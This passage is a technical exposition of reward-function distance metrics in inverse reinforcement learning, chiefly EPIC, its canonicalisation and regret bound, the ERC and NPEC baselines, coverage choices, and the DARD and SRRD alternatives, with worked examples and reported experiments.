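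The algorithms should all learn rewards with the same inputs. Arora and Doshi's survey allows three kinds of reward function, $R(s)$, $R(s,a)$ and $R(s,a,s')$, and the choice among them can alter the result more than the choice of algorithm does. Suppose the maximum-margin programme for the chain may assign a reward to each state and action, and we measure each gap by the difference in return between the two actions. A penalty below 0.5 then gives −1 for choosing left in any state, 0 for choosing right in state 1, and 1 for choosing right in states 2 and 3. This mostly rewards choosing right, whereas the state-only solutions rewarded reaching state 3. Making every reward state-only isn't always possible, because the state-only form of AIRL needs next states, which the data may not contain.

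Features restrict the recovered reward in the same way. An algorithm whose single feature marks state 3 can only return multiples of (0, 0, 1), so two algorithms with this single feature may agree only because they share it.

The recovered reward depends directly on the discount factor. If we analyse the same behaviour with $\gamma=0.9$, the state-only maximum entropy reward is about (−1.39, −1.08, −0.04), and the rescaled value of state 2 drops from 0.39 to 0.23. Two research groups could run the same algorithm on the same data and get different rewards because one kept the default discount factor and the other changed it.

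Tuning effort is harder to equalise. The penalty $\lambda$, the reliability $\beta$ and the prior all change the recovered reward, and AIRL also has network sizes, learning rates and a stopping time. If someone tries many settings for one method and uses the defaults for another, the comparison partly reflects the difference in tuning. Most applications have no true reward to tune against, so the methods also need the same criterion for choosing settings, such as the likelihood of held-out demonstrations.

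Finally, implementations with the same name may solve different problems. Snoswell and colleagues found that when the dynamics are random, the published algorithms for the 2008 maximum entropy model only approximate the quantities needed to compute the gradient, which the original authors confirmed. They also found that most code online follows these algorithms. Their own exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments. Sanghvi and colleagues describe two approximations that economists use deliberately. The conditional choice probability method estimates the expert's policy once and uses that estimate instead of repeatedly calculating soft values. The nested pseudo-likelihood method repeats this with successively better policies, and it converges to the exact solution if the first estimate is close enough. Both methods need less computation, but with limited data they can return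 a reward that differs from the exact maximum causal entropy solution.

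## Computing the EPIC distance step by step

In the chain, we could compare state-only rewards by shifting and rescaling them by hand, because adding a constant was the only shaping available. A reward that also depends on the action or the next state can include shaping from any potential, so we need a general way to remove it. To compute the EPIC distance, Gleave and colleagues replace each reward with a canonical version that is identical for all its shaped variants, then measure how well the two canonical versions correlate.

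### Removing the shaping

The first step needs a distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$ over states and a distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ over actions. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two states drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}_S$, and $A$ an action drawn from $\mathcal{D}_A$. The canonical version of $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

This is simpler than it looks. Write $M(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ for the average reward of leaving state $s$ by a random action to a random state, and $\bar M$ for the average of $M$ over states. Then

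$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma \bar M .$$

The two middle terms are potential shaping with $M$ as the potential, and the last term is a constant. So $C(R)$ is a shaped version of $R$ and has the same optimal policies. The average canonical reward for leaving any state is zero, and for $\gamma<1$, no other shaped version of $R$ has this property.

To check that shaping disappears, add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to $R$ and follow $\Phi$ through the four terms, with $\bar\Phi$ for its average over $\mathcal{D}_S$.

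| Term of $C(R)$ | What $\Phi$ adds to it |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The right-hand column sums to zero. The second term removes the potential of the next state, the third removes that of the current state, and the fourth cancels the averages of $\Phi$ that the second and third introduce. The argument doesn't use the dynamics, but it does require $S$ and $S'$ to have the same distribution, since otherwise the averages of $\Phi(S)$ and $\Phi(S')$ could differ.

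We can apply this to $R_2$, the rescaled and shaped version of $R_1$ from the chain. Canonicalisation needs a reward for every pair of states, including transitions that are impossible in the chain, so we compute these rewards with the formula $2R_1 + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

| $R_2$ | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | Average $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| from 2 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10/3 |
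| from 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4/3 |

With uniform $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$, the overall average $\bar M$ is −4/3. The canonical reward for moving from state 2 to state 3 is therefore $-2 + \tfrac12(-\tfrac43) + \tfrac{10}{3} - \tfrac12(-\tfrac43) = \tfrac43$. The same calculation gives 4/3 for every transition into state 3 and −2/3 for every transition into state 1 or 2. The canonical version of $R_1$ is 2/3 for entering state 3 and −1/3 otherwise, exactly half these values.

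Three of the nine entries describe impossible transitions: from 1 to 3, from 2 to itself and from 3 to 1. Gleave and colleagues include such transitions deliberately, because they may become possible in another environment. However, an algorithm has usually had no data on them, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore relies on inaccurate reward values. Gleave and colleagues show that if the reward for going from $x$ to $x'$ by action $u$ is wrong by $\lambda > 0$, the shaping that canonicalisation applies changes by at most $\lambda\,(1+\gamma\mathcal{D}_S(x))\,\mathcal{D}_A(u)\,\mathcal{D}_S(x')$. In the chain, this bound is $7\lambda/36$, or about a fifth of the error. A single wrong value has less effect when the distributions cover more states and actions.

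### Correlating what remains

The second step needs a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over transitions. Each transition drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ has a canonical reward $X$ under the first reward function and $Y$ under the second. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(X,Y)}{2}} .$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the average product of the standardised variables $Z(X)$ and $Z(Y)$, where standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. $Z(X)$ therefore stays the same if we add a constant to $X$ or multiply it by a positive number. Canonicalisation is linear, so rescaling a reward only rescales its canonical version. Rewards that differ by shaping and positive rescaling are therefore at distance 0. These include $R_1$ and $R_2$, whose raw values had a correlation of only 0.125 over the six moves. Multiplying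 by a negative number changes the sign of $Z(X)$, so $R_1$ and $-R_1$ are at distance 1, the maximum.

Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z(X)-Z(Y))^2\big] = 2 - 2\rho(X,Y) = 4\,D_{\text{EPIC}}^2 ,$$

so EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the standardised canonical rewards. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality because root-mean-square differences do. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two standardised rewards, seen as vectors, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$. Uncorrelated rewards are therefore at 0.707, not at 0.5. The square root also makes small disagreements look large, since even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.071.

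The correlation is undefined if either canonical reward is constant, because a constant reward has zero standard deviation. It is therefore undefined for the zero reward, which maximum margin returns for the chain when the penalty $\lambda$ is above 3.

### A shortcut for state-only rewards

If the reward depends only on the current state, then $M(s)$ is just $R(s)$, and the canonical form becomes

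$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s) + \gamma R(s') - R(s) - \gamma\bar R = \gamma\big(R(s') - \bar R\big).$$

For a state-only reward, the current state's reward cancels in the canonical form, leaving the next state's reward. The factor $\gamma$ and the constant $\bar R$ don't affect the correlation. So the EPIC distance between two state-only rewards is the Pearson distance between their raw reward values, with each state weighted by how often it is the next state under $\mathcal{D}$. It can be calculated without computing the expectations in the canonical form.

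Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same shortcut for rewards of the next state, whose canonical form is $R(s')-\bar R$. They needed it to judge rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The reward for a simulated robot was the match between a picture of it and a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reference reward was 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and in that case the correlation has a simple form:

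$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(R_{\text{goal}})}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}\Big(\text{mean of } R \text{ in goal states} - \text{mean of } R \text{ elsewhere}\Big).$$

The distance is small when the reward separates goal states from the rest by a wide gap relative to its overall spread.

For the chain, let $\mathcal{D}$ be uniform over the six state-action pairs. Two of the six moves end in each state, so every state has weight one third. The rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) are perfectly correlated, so their distance is 0.

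The vector (−1, 0, 1) already has mean 0, and subtracting the mean of (0, 0, 1) from its entries gives (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). The two centered vectors have dot product 1 and lengths $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{2/3}$, so their correlation is $\sqrt3/2$, about 0.866, and the distance is 0.259. The formula for goal states gives the same correlation. The standard deviations are 0.471 for (0, 0, 1) and 0.816 for (−1, 0, 1), and the gap is 1.5, so the correlation is $0.471/0.816\times1.5=0.866$.

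The same calculation for the other state-only rewards in the chain gives these distances.

| | (0, 0, 1) | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum entropy | (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.259 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.166 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.197 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.064 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0 |

The order matches the rescaled values of state 2, which were 0, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.5. The maximum entropy reward is much closer to the middle maximum-margin solution than to the other two. It is only 0.031 from the Boltzmann-rational reward, yet the two rewards led to opposite choices when an agent had to pick between state 2 and a gamble on state 3. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two rewards always lead to the same choice. The loss in that example was small because the two options were almost equally good under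 either reward.

The shortcut fails when a reward depends on the action. AIRL's state-action reward for the chain was $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which differs from the state-only maximum entropy reward by potential shaping on all six possible moves, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.257. Because $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ doesn't take the next state as an input, the difference between the two rewards is no longer shaping on impossible jumps, and canonicalisation doesn't remove it. The nonzero distance is correct if the comparison has to hold under any dynamics, since the two rewards led to opposite behaviour when the chain's controls were swapped, but it is misleading for a user who will never change the chain.

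### What a distance of 0.259 means

Going right everywhere is optimal under both (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), so optimizing either reward causes no regret under the other in the original chain. The two differ only in how much reward they assign to state 2 relative to state 1.

Suppose state 3 becomes unreachable, so that an agent that goes right from state 2 stays in state 2. Under (−1, 0, 1), the best plan from state 1 is to move to state 2 and stay there, which returns −1. Staying in state 1 forever returns −2. Under (0, 0, 1), every plan returns 0, so an agent trained on it might do either. If it stays in state 1, its return under (−1, 0, 1) is 1 lower than the best plan's. Like (0, 0, 1), the reward (−1, −1, 1) gives states 1 and 2 the same value, which is why the distance between these two rewards is 0.

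The distance could have been as large as 0.707. In the chain, going right everywhere is optimal for a non-constant state-only reward exactly when state 3 has a higher value than state 1 and, after we rescale the reward so that these values are 1 and 0, the value of state 2 is between −1 and 1. The two extremes, (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), are uncorrelated, so their distance is 0.707. Optimal demonstrations in this small environment are therefore compatible with state-only rewards that are as far apart as unrelated ones. The distance of 0.259 corresponds to an angle of 30° out of a possible 90°.

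Gleave and colleagues found a similar distance, 0.27, between the two rewards for their cliff grid. They also used coverage that was uniform over states and actions, with deterministic next states.

### An upper bound on regret

A distance is more useful if a small value guarantees something about behaviour. The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues concerns two rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ with optimal policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Writing $G_A$ for expected return under $R_A$, it states that

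$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The left-hand side is the regret under $R_A$ of optimising $R_B$ instead. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square of $R_A$ under $\mathcal{D}$. The constant $K$ measures how well $\mathcal{D}$ covers the transitions the two policies take. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most $K$ times that transition's probability under $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives zero probability to a transition that either optimal policy makes, no finite $K$ exists and the bound does not apply.

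The proof has three steps, and each contributes a factor to the 16:

1. If two rewards differ by $\delta$ on average over $\mathcal{D}$, any policy that $\mathcal{D}$ covers has returns under them that differ by at most $K\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The regret involves two such differences, hence a factor of 2.
2. Applied to the standardised rewards, $\delta$ is at most their root-mean-square difference, which is twice the EPIC distance. This is another factor of 2.
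3. Undoing the standardisation multiplies the regret by the size of $C(R_A)$. Each of the four terms in the canonical form is at most as large as $R_A$, which gives a factor of 4.

In the chain, let $R_A = (0,0,1)$ and $R_B = (-1,0,1)$, with coverage that is uniform over all 18 combinations of state, action and next state. The next states are still uniform, so the distance is still 0.259. The optimal policies eventually go right in state 3 at every step. This transition has probability 1/18 under $\mathcal{D}$, so $K = 18$. The size of $R_A$ is $\sqrt{1/3}$, so the regret bound is about 86. The true regret is 0 and no policy's regret exceeds 1, so the bound would exclude a policy only if the distance were below 0.003.

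The theorem is better suited to showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does, for either reward. It also applies to environments nobody has tested. With uniform coverage, $K$ never needs to exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions, whatever the dynamics. Leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage can give a smaller $K$ and a tighter bound.

The proof assumes that canonical rewards have a mean of zero under $\mathcal{D}$. Gleave and colleagues establish this only when $\mathcal{D}$ draws the state, action and next state independently, using the same distributions as the canonicalisation. Their definition of EPIC allows other choices of $\mathcal{D}$, and their experiments use them, but Skalse and colleagues point out that these choices break some of the theoretical results. The calculation for the chain therefore used all 18 combinations of state, action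 and next state, not just the six possible moves.

Skalse and colleagues also extend the bound beyond optimal policies. If $R_B$ ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching from the second to the first reduces the return under $R_A$ by at most a constant times $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ times the EPIC distance. They still call EPIC unsound because they think regret should be measured against the range of achievable returns rather than the size of the reward.

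In continuous environments, an optimal policy may follow a path so thin that it has probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$. Changing the reward along that path would then not affect the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward changes at a limited rate between nearby transitions (a Lipschitz condition). They then replace $K$ with a measure, based on the Wasserstein distance, of how far $\mathcal{D}$ is from the policies' transitions.

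EPIC distance gives no matching lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever it does. If rewards don't depend on the action, all policies there have the same expected return, so regret is zero even between $R_1$ and $-R_1$, whose EPIC distance is 1. Any distance that distinguishes between such rewards will overstate the consequences in some environment. A large EPIC distance therefore means that two rewards could lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not that they will in the one at hand.

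### Estimating the distance from samples

With a handful of states we can compute every expectation exactly. In larger environments, Gleave and colleagues use two batches of samples. One, $B_V$, contains $N_V$ transitions from the coverage distribution. The other, $B_M$, contains $N_M$ pairs of a state $x$ and an action $u$ from $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{D}_A$. They use $B_M$ to estimate $M(s)$, the average reward of leaving a state. If $\hat M(s)$ is the mean of $R(s,u,x)$ over all the pairs in $B_M$, the approximate canonical reward of a transition in $B_V$ is

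$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma \hat M(s') - \hat M(s).$$

They then correlate the approximate canonical rewards over $B_V$. The formula leaves out the last term of the exact version because that term is the same for every transition, and adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Estimating the term would take on the order of $N_M^2$ more reward evaluations.

Shaping still cancels exactly in this approximation, up to a constant. Tracing $\Phi$ through the three remaining terms, as in the earlier table, leaves $(\gamma^2-\gamma)$ times the average of $\Phi$ over $B_M$, which is the same for every transition if they all share one batch. A small batch can distort the distance between rewards that aren't equivalent, but apart from rounding error it can't produce a nonzero distance between equivalent ones.

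The number of reward evaluations is proportional to $N_V \times N_M$. In the EPIC paper's main experiments, both batches have 32,768 samples, which requires about 1.07 billion evaluations. With 4,096 samples each, the number falls to about 17 million. Collecting the samples takes relatively little computation, because it requires only about $N_V+N_M$ steps in the environment and no policy training.

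Smaller batches can be enough for some purposes. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, estimate the canonical form from 1,024 samples, for rewards that don't depend on the action. Their simulated robots first learn a set of skills, each with its own learned reward. For a new task, the method selects the skill whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance to the task's reward, without trying out any skills. This requires the task's reward function and the approximate bounds of the robot's workspace, within which the method samples uniformly.

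### Two simpler alternatives

Gleave and colleagues compare EPIC with two baselines. One is episode return correlation (ERC), the Pearson distance between episode returns under the two rewards. ERC is appealing because agents maximise returns and because it requires no canonicalisation. In an infinite discounted problem, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each return. If all episodes start in the same state, this term is constant and doesn't change the Pearson distance. For the shift to be constant when episodes stop after finitely many steps, they must also share an end state.

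If the starting state varies, the ERC distance between equivalent rewards can be large. Suppose the episodes in the chain always go right and start equally often in states 1, 2 and 3. Their returns are 1, 2 and 2 under $R_1$, and 0, −2 and 0 under the equivalent reward $R_2$. The correlation is −0.5, so the ERC distance is 0.87. Gleave and colleagues show that choosing the right potential can bring the ERC distance between any two rewards arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

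The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches through all rescaled and shaped versions of $R_A$ for the one closest to $R_B$:

$$D_{\text{NPEC}}(R_A,R_B) = \frac{\inf_{R\equiv R_A}\lVert R - R_B\rVert_p}{\inf_{R\equiv 0}\lVert R - R_B\rVert_p},$$

where $R\equiv R_A$ means that $R$ is $R_A$ up to positive rescaling and potential shaping. Without the denominator, doubling $R_B$ would double the distance. Letting both rewards vary would be no help, because one could shrink them both towards zero and make every distance zero. The ratio is between 0 and 1 and ignores shaping and scale, but it isn't always symmetric. In an undiscounted example with two states that the agent never leaves, the rewards (0, 2) and (1, 1) are at distance 1/2 in one direction and 1 in the other. NPEC is therefore not a pseudometric in general.

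The search is also difficult in practice. Outside small environments, Gleave and colleagues represent the potential with a neural network and search for the minimum by gradient descent. Imperfect optimisation makes both the numerator and the denominator too large, so the ratio can be too high or too low. In two simulated locomotion tasks, the estimates often exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC, ERC and NPEC on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is sparse, giving 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and another is a shaped version of it. The correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. ERC's error comes from the random starting position in PointMass. NPEC's error comes from a failure of optimisation,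 because the exact minimum would have been zero.

The running times below are for 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards. The last column gives the width of the widest 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small batches | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, large batches | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |

The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC, but its appendix gives 29,769 seconds (about 8.3 hours), which is the figure used here. NPEC is much slower than EPIC by either figure. Training policies on the rewards, which rollout evaluation requires, would have taken about four hours with three runs per reward.

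ERC did better than EPIC at comparing rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The rewards encouraged either running or backflips, forwards or backwards. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. The Hopper rewards all had similar shaping, so ERC's sensitivity to shaping did no harm. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in such cases because it is easy to implement, but they advise against using it alone.

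## Choosing the transitions on which rewards are compared

The EPIC distance between (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) was 0.259 because the coverage distribution gave all three states of the chain equal weight as next states. Other weights give different distances. For example, if the data comes from an agent that spends most of its time in state 3, the next state might be 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The correlation then rises from 0.87 to 0.93 and the distance falls to 0.184. If no transition in the data ends in state 1, the distance is 0, because state 1 is the only state where the two rewards differ. With weights of 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, the distance rises to 0.471.

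Ordinary policies produce differences of this kind. An agent that picks left and right at random enters the three states equally often in the long run, which gives a distance of 0.259. The expert whose demonstrations the algorithms learned from enters them about 3%, 21% and 76% of the time, which gives 0.159. A perfect expert that starts in state 1 and always goes right never enters state 1, so the distance is 0. All three figures are correct, but they average the disagreement over different situations, and data from a more competent demonstrator contains fewer situations.

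The choice of transitions affects both steps of the EPIC calculation. In their experiments, Gleave and colleagues take the state and action distributions for canonicalisation from the coverage sample, so changing the coverage changes how shaping is removed as well as which transitions the rewards are correlated over. If a state is missing from both steps, its reward has no effect on the distance.

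### A small distance with a large regret

Rare states can matter a great deal to an agent that optimises the reward. Suppose the true rewards for states 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0, 1) and the recovered rewards are (3, 0, 1). An agent trained on the recovered reward goes to state 1 from everywhere and stays there. If it starts in state 1 or 2, it earns nothing under the true reward. With equal weights on the three states, the distance is 0.77, a clear warning. But if only one transition in 10,000 ends in state 1, and the rest are split evenly between the other two states, the distance is 0.03. Making transitions to state 1 even rarer would bring the distance closer to zero without reducing the regret.

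This doesn't contradict the regret bound for EPIC. The agent in state 1 makes the same move at every step, and that move has a probability of at most 1/10,000 in the data, so the constant $K$ in the bound is at least 10,000 and the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The bound is informative only if the data cover the transitions that both optimal policies make, including the policy for the wrong reward, but demonstrations cover only the expert's transitions.

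Ideally, the coverage would resemble the transitions produced by the optimal policies for the two rewards. But finding those policies is often intractable, and the environment where the reward will be used may be unknown, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage over plausible transitions.

### Random, expert and mixed rollouts

Gleave and colleagues tested this advice in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned ones. Two came from AIRL, one from regression on labelled rewards, and one from preferences between pairs of trajectories. They also built a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal.

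They collected transitions in seven ways:

- **Random** rollouts choose every action uniformly at random.
- **Expert** rollouts follow a policy trained on the true reward.
- **Mixture** rollouts alternate between the two, with a 5% chance of switching at each step.
- **Shuffled** transitions combine states, actions and next states drawn independently from random rollouts.
- **Gaussian** transitions draw every component of the state and next state from a standard normal distribution.
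- **Jail** rollouts are random but confined to a tiny square that excludes the goal.
- **Wrong corner** rollouts go to the corner opposite the goal.

Here are the EPIC distances from the true reward.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Shuffled | Gaussian | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
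| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

Across the first three columns, the distances for the four learned rewards change by less than a factor of two, and the ranking stays the same. The simpler baselines, NPEC (the nearest-point distance) and episode return correlation, were less stable. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was with random rollouts, but only twice as far with expert rollouts. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 for episode return correlation and stayed between 5 and 8.5 for EPIC.

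The last four columns show results for deliberately bad choices of transitions. The ranking of the learned rewards stays the same with shuffled and Gaussian sampling but changes in the jail and the wrong corner. The paper's text mentions only one change in ranking, but its table shows two. In the jail, the regression reward looks almost as bad as the state-only AIRL reward, although it is the best of the four elsewhere. The goal can't be reached from the jail, so the comparison covers only a small region where the true reward varies little.

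Mirage is a worse case. A policy trained on it scored −30.4 under the true reward, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.19. Under random rollouts, however, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. Under expert rollouts its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. The mirage state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert policy doesn't need to go there. The mixture gets around the wall during its expert phases and moves away from the expert's path during its random ones. It reaches the mirage state often enough to raise the distance to 0.397, about the same as for the state-only AIRL reward.

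In the random rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, a relative error of about 108%, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. An interval that wide around a small distance suggests that a few rare transitions account for most of the disagreement. The expert rollouts provided no such evidence, because an interval around 0.00005 is negligible however wide it is in relative terms.

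One theoretical advantage of sampling states independently is that the proof of EPIC's regret bound covers it. But many of the transitions it produces can't happen. In the table, the same regression reward is more than three times as far from the true reward under shuffled transitions as under random rollouts, and eleven times as far under Gaussian transitions.

### Learned rewards on impossible transitions

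EPIC's canonicalisation evaluates rewards on impossible transitions even if the coverage sample contains none. A reward defined by a formula has sensible values for these transitions, but a learned reward has been fitted only to transitions that occurred, so its output for any others is unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. The robot never experiences anything similar, so the learned reward for this transition is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

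A single wrong value on an impossible transition can make the EPIC distance large. Suppose an algorithm recovers $R_1$ exactly on the chain's six possible moves but assigns 10 instead of 1 to the impossible jump from state 1 to state 3. This raises the average reward for leaving state 1 from 1/3 to 10/3. Canonicalisation subtracts this average from every move out of state 1 and adds half of it to every move into state 1. Over the six possible moves, the correlation with the canonical version of $R_1$ drops from 1 to 0.52, and the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.49. The error cannot change how any agent behaves in the chain, so the large distance is misleading unless the dynamics might change to make the jump possible.

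### DARD's canonical form

DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, avoids most of these evaluations by using a model of the environment. The model $T$ gives the distribution of the next state for any state and action, and it can itself be learned from data. DARD replaces EPIC's canonical form with

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

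where $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$ and $S''$ a state it could reach from $s'$, each by a random action. The distance is again the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.

Shaping cancels much as it did for EPIC. The second term removes the potential of $s'$ and leaves $\gamma^2\Phi(S'')$. The third removes the potential of $s$ and leaves $-\gamma\Phi(S')$. The last term cancels both remaining terms. This works for any distribution of $S'$ and $S''$, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have zero distance even if the model is badly wrong.

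The second and third terms use only transitions that are possible under the model. The last one, $\gamma R(S',A,S'')$, can still use impossible transitions, because it pairs a successor of $s$ with a successor of $s'$, and the second need not be reachable from the first. For the move from state 2 to state 3 in the chain, $S'$ is 1 or 3 and $S''$ is 2 or 3. One of the four combinations, the jump from 1 to 3, is impossible, and the same proportion holds for each of the six moves. In a large environment, $S'$ and $S''$ are at least close to each other, whereas EPIC pairs states from anywhere.

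### Two tests with learned rewards

The DARD experiments use two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding other balls that move randomly. In Reacher, a robot arm must bring its tip to a target. In both, one of the comparison rewards was artificial, consisting of a shaped version of the true reward on feasible transitions and pure noise on the rest. The learned rewards came from regression on the shaped reward or from preferences. Another regression model was trained on randomly paired states like those EPIC queries, so such inputs were familiar to it. The table gives each model's distances from the true reward under random rollouts, and the average return of policies trained on that model, measured with the true reward.

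| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

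In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the two regression models do equally well, but the EPIC distance is 0.014 for one and 0.690 for the other, the ordinary regression model. The plain Pearson distance, which does not remove shaping, is 0.642 for both, so the difference comes from canonicalisation, which did more harm than good for the ordinary model. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward ahead of the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much. DARD ranks them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward. That gap is small compared with the gap in returns, so the size of a DARD distance is a poor guide to how much return is at stake.

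DARD values also depend on coverage. In Reacher, the regression reward has a DARD distance of 0.050 under random rollouts and 0.184 under expert rollouts. The models ranked in the same order under both kinds of coverage in each environment, but values from one kind are not comparable with values from the other. One reason may be the penalty for large actions. In a test with 128 randomly weighted Reacher rewards, this penalty contributed much more to the distance under random rollouts than under expert rollouts, because the expert mostly makes small movements near the target.

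Some design choices in these experiments favour DARD. For Bouncing Balls, the experimenters gave the reward models a squared distance between successive states as an input because it goes wrong when objects teleport. For Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time step so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

DARD can fail when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards. It subtracts these rewards from one another, which leaves mostly the noise in the learned model. In the original PointMaze, where one time step changes the reward very little, a reward learned by regression was 0.195 from the true reward under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. Making each time step five times as long reduced these distances to 0.016 and 0.006. EPIC also had an easier task in this maze because the true reward does not depend on the next state. The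 learned models mostly did not depend on it either, so impossible next states caused little error.

An inaccurate transition model is another source of error. Versions of DARD with a learned model gave nearly the same results, except for Reacher under expert rollouts, where the distance for the regression reward was 0.143 instead of 0.184. The learned model overestimated how far the arm moves near the target, so it often predicted that the tip would be well outside the goal region, where rewards are easier to predict. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* also describes a driving model trained on data without collisions. With such a model, two rewards that differ only on collisions may be at distance 0. If the coverage sample contains collisions, DARD still detects the difference, because the first term of the canonical form uses the sampled transition itself.

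### SRRD for rewards known only on a sample

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider rewards defined only for a sample of transitions. Such samples are usually small compared with the set of conceivable transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can produce at most 400 different transitions.

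EPIC's sample formula divides a sum of rewards by the number of transitions there would be from a state if none were missing. If many are missing, the sum is too small, and canonicalisation subtracts too little of the shaping. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues give every transition a reward of 1 and compute the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times, adding shaping from a different random potential each time. The result should always be the same, and it is when all transitions are present. Its standard deviation is 2.84 when about a third are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

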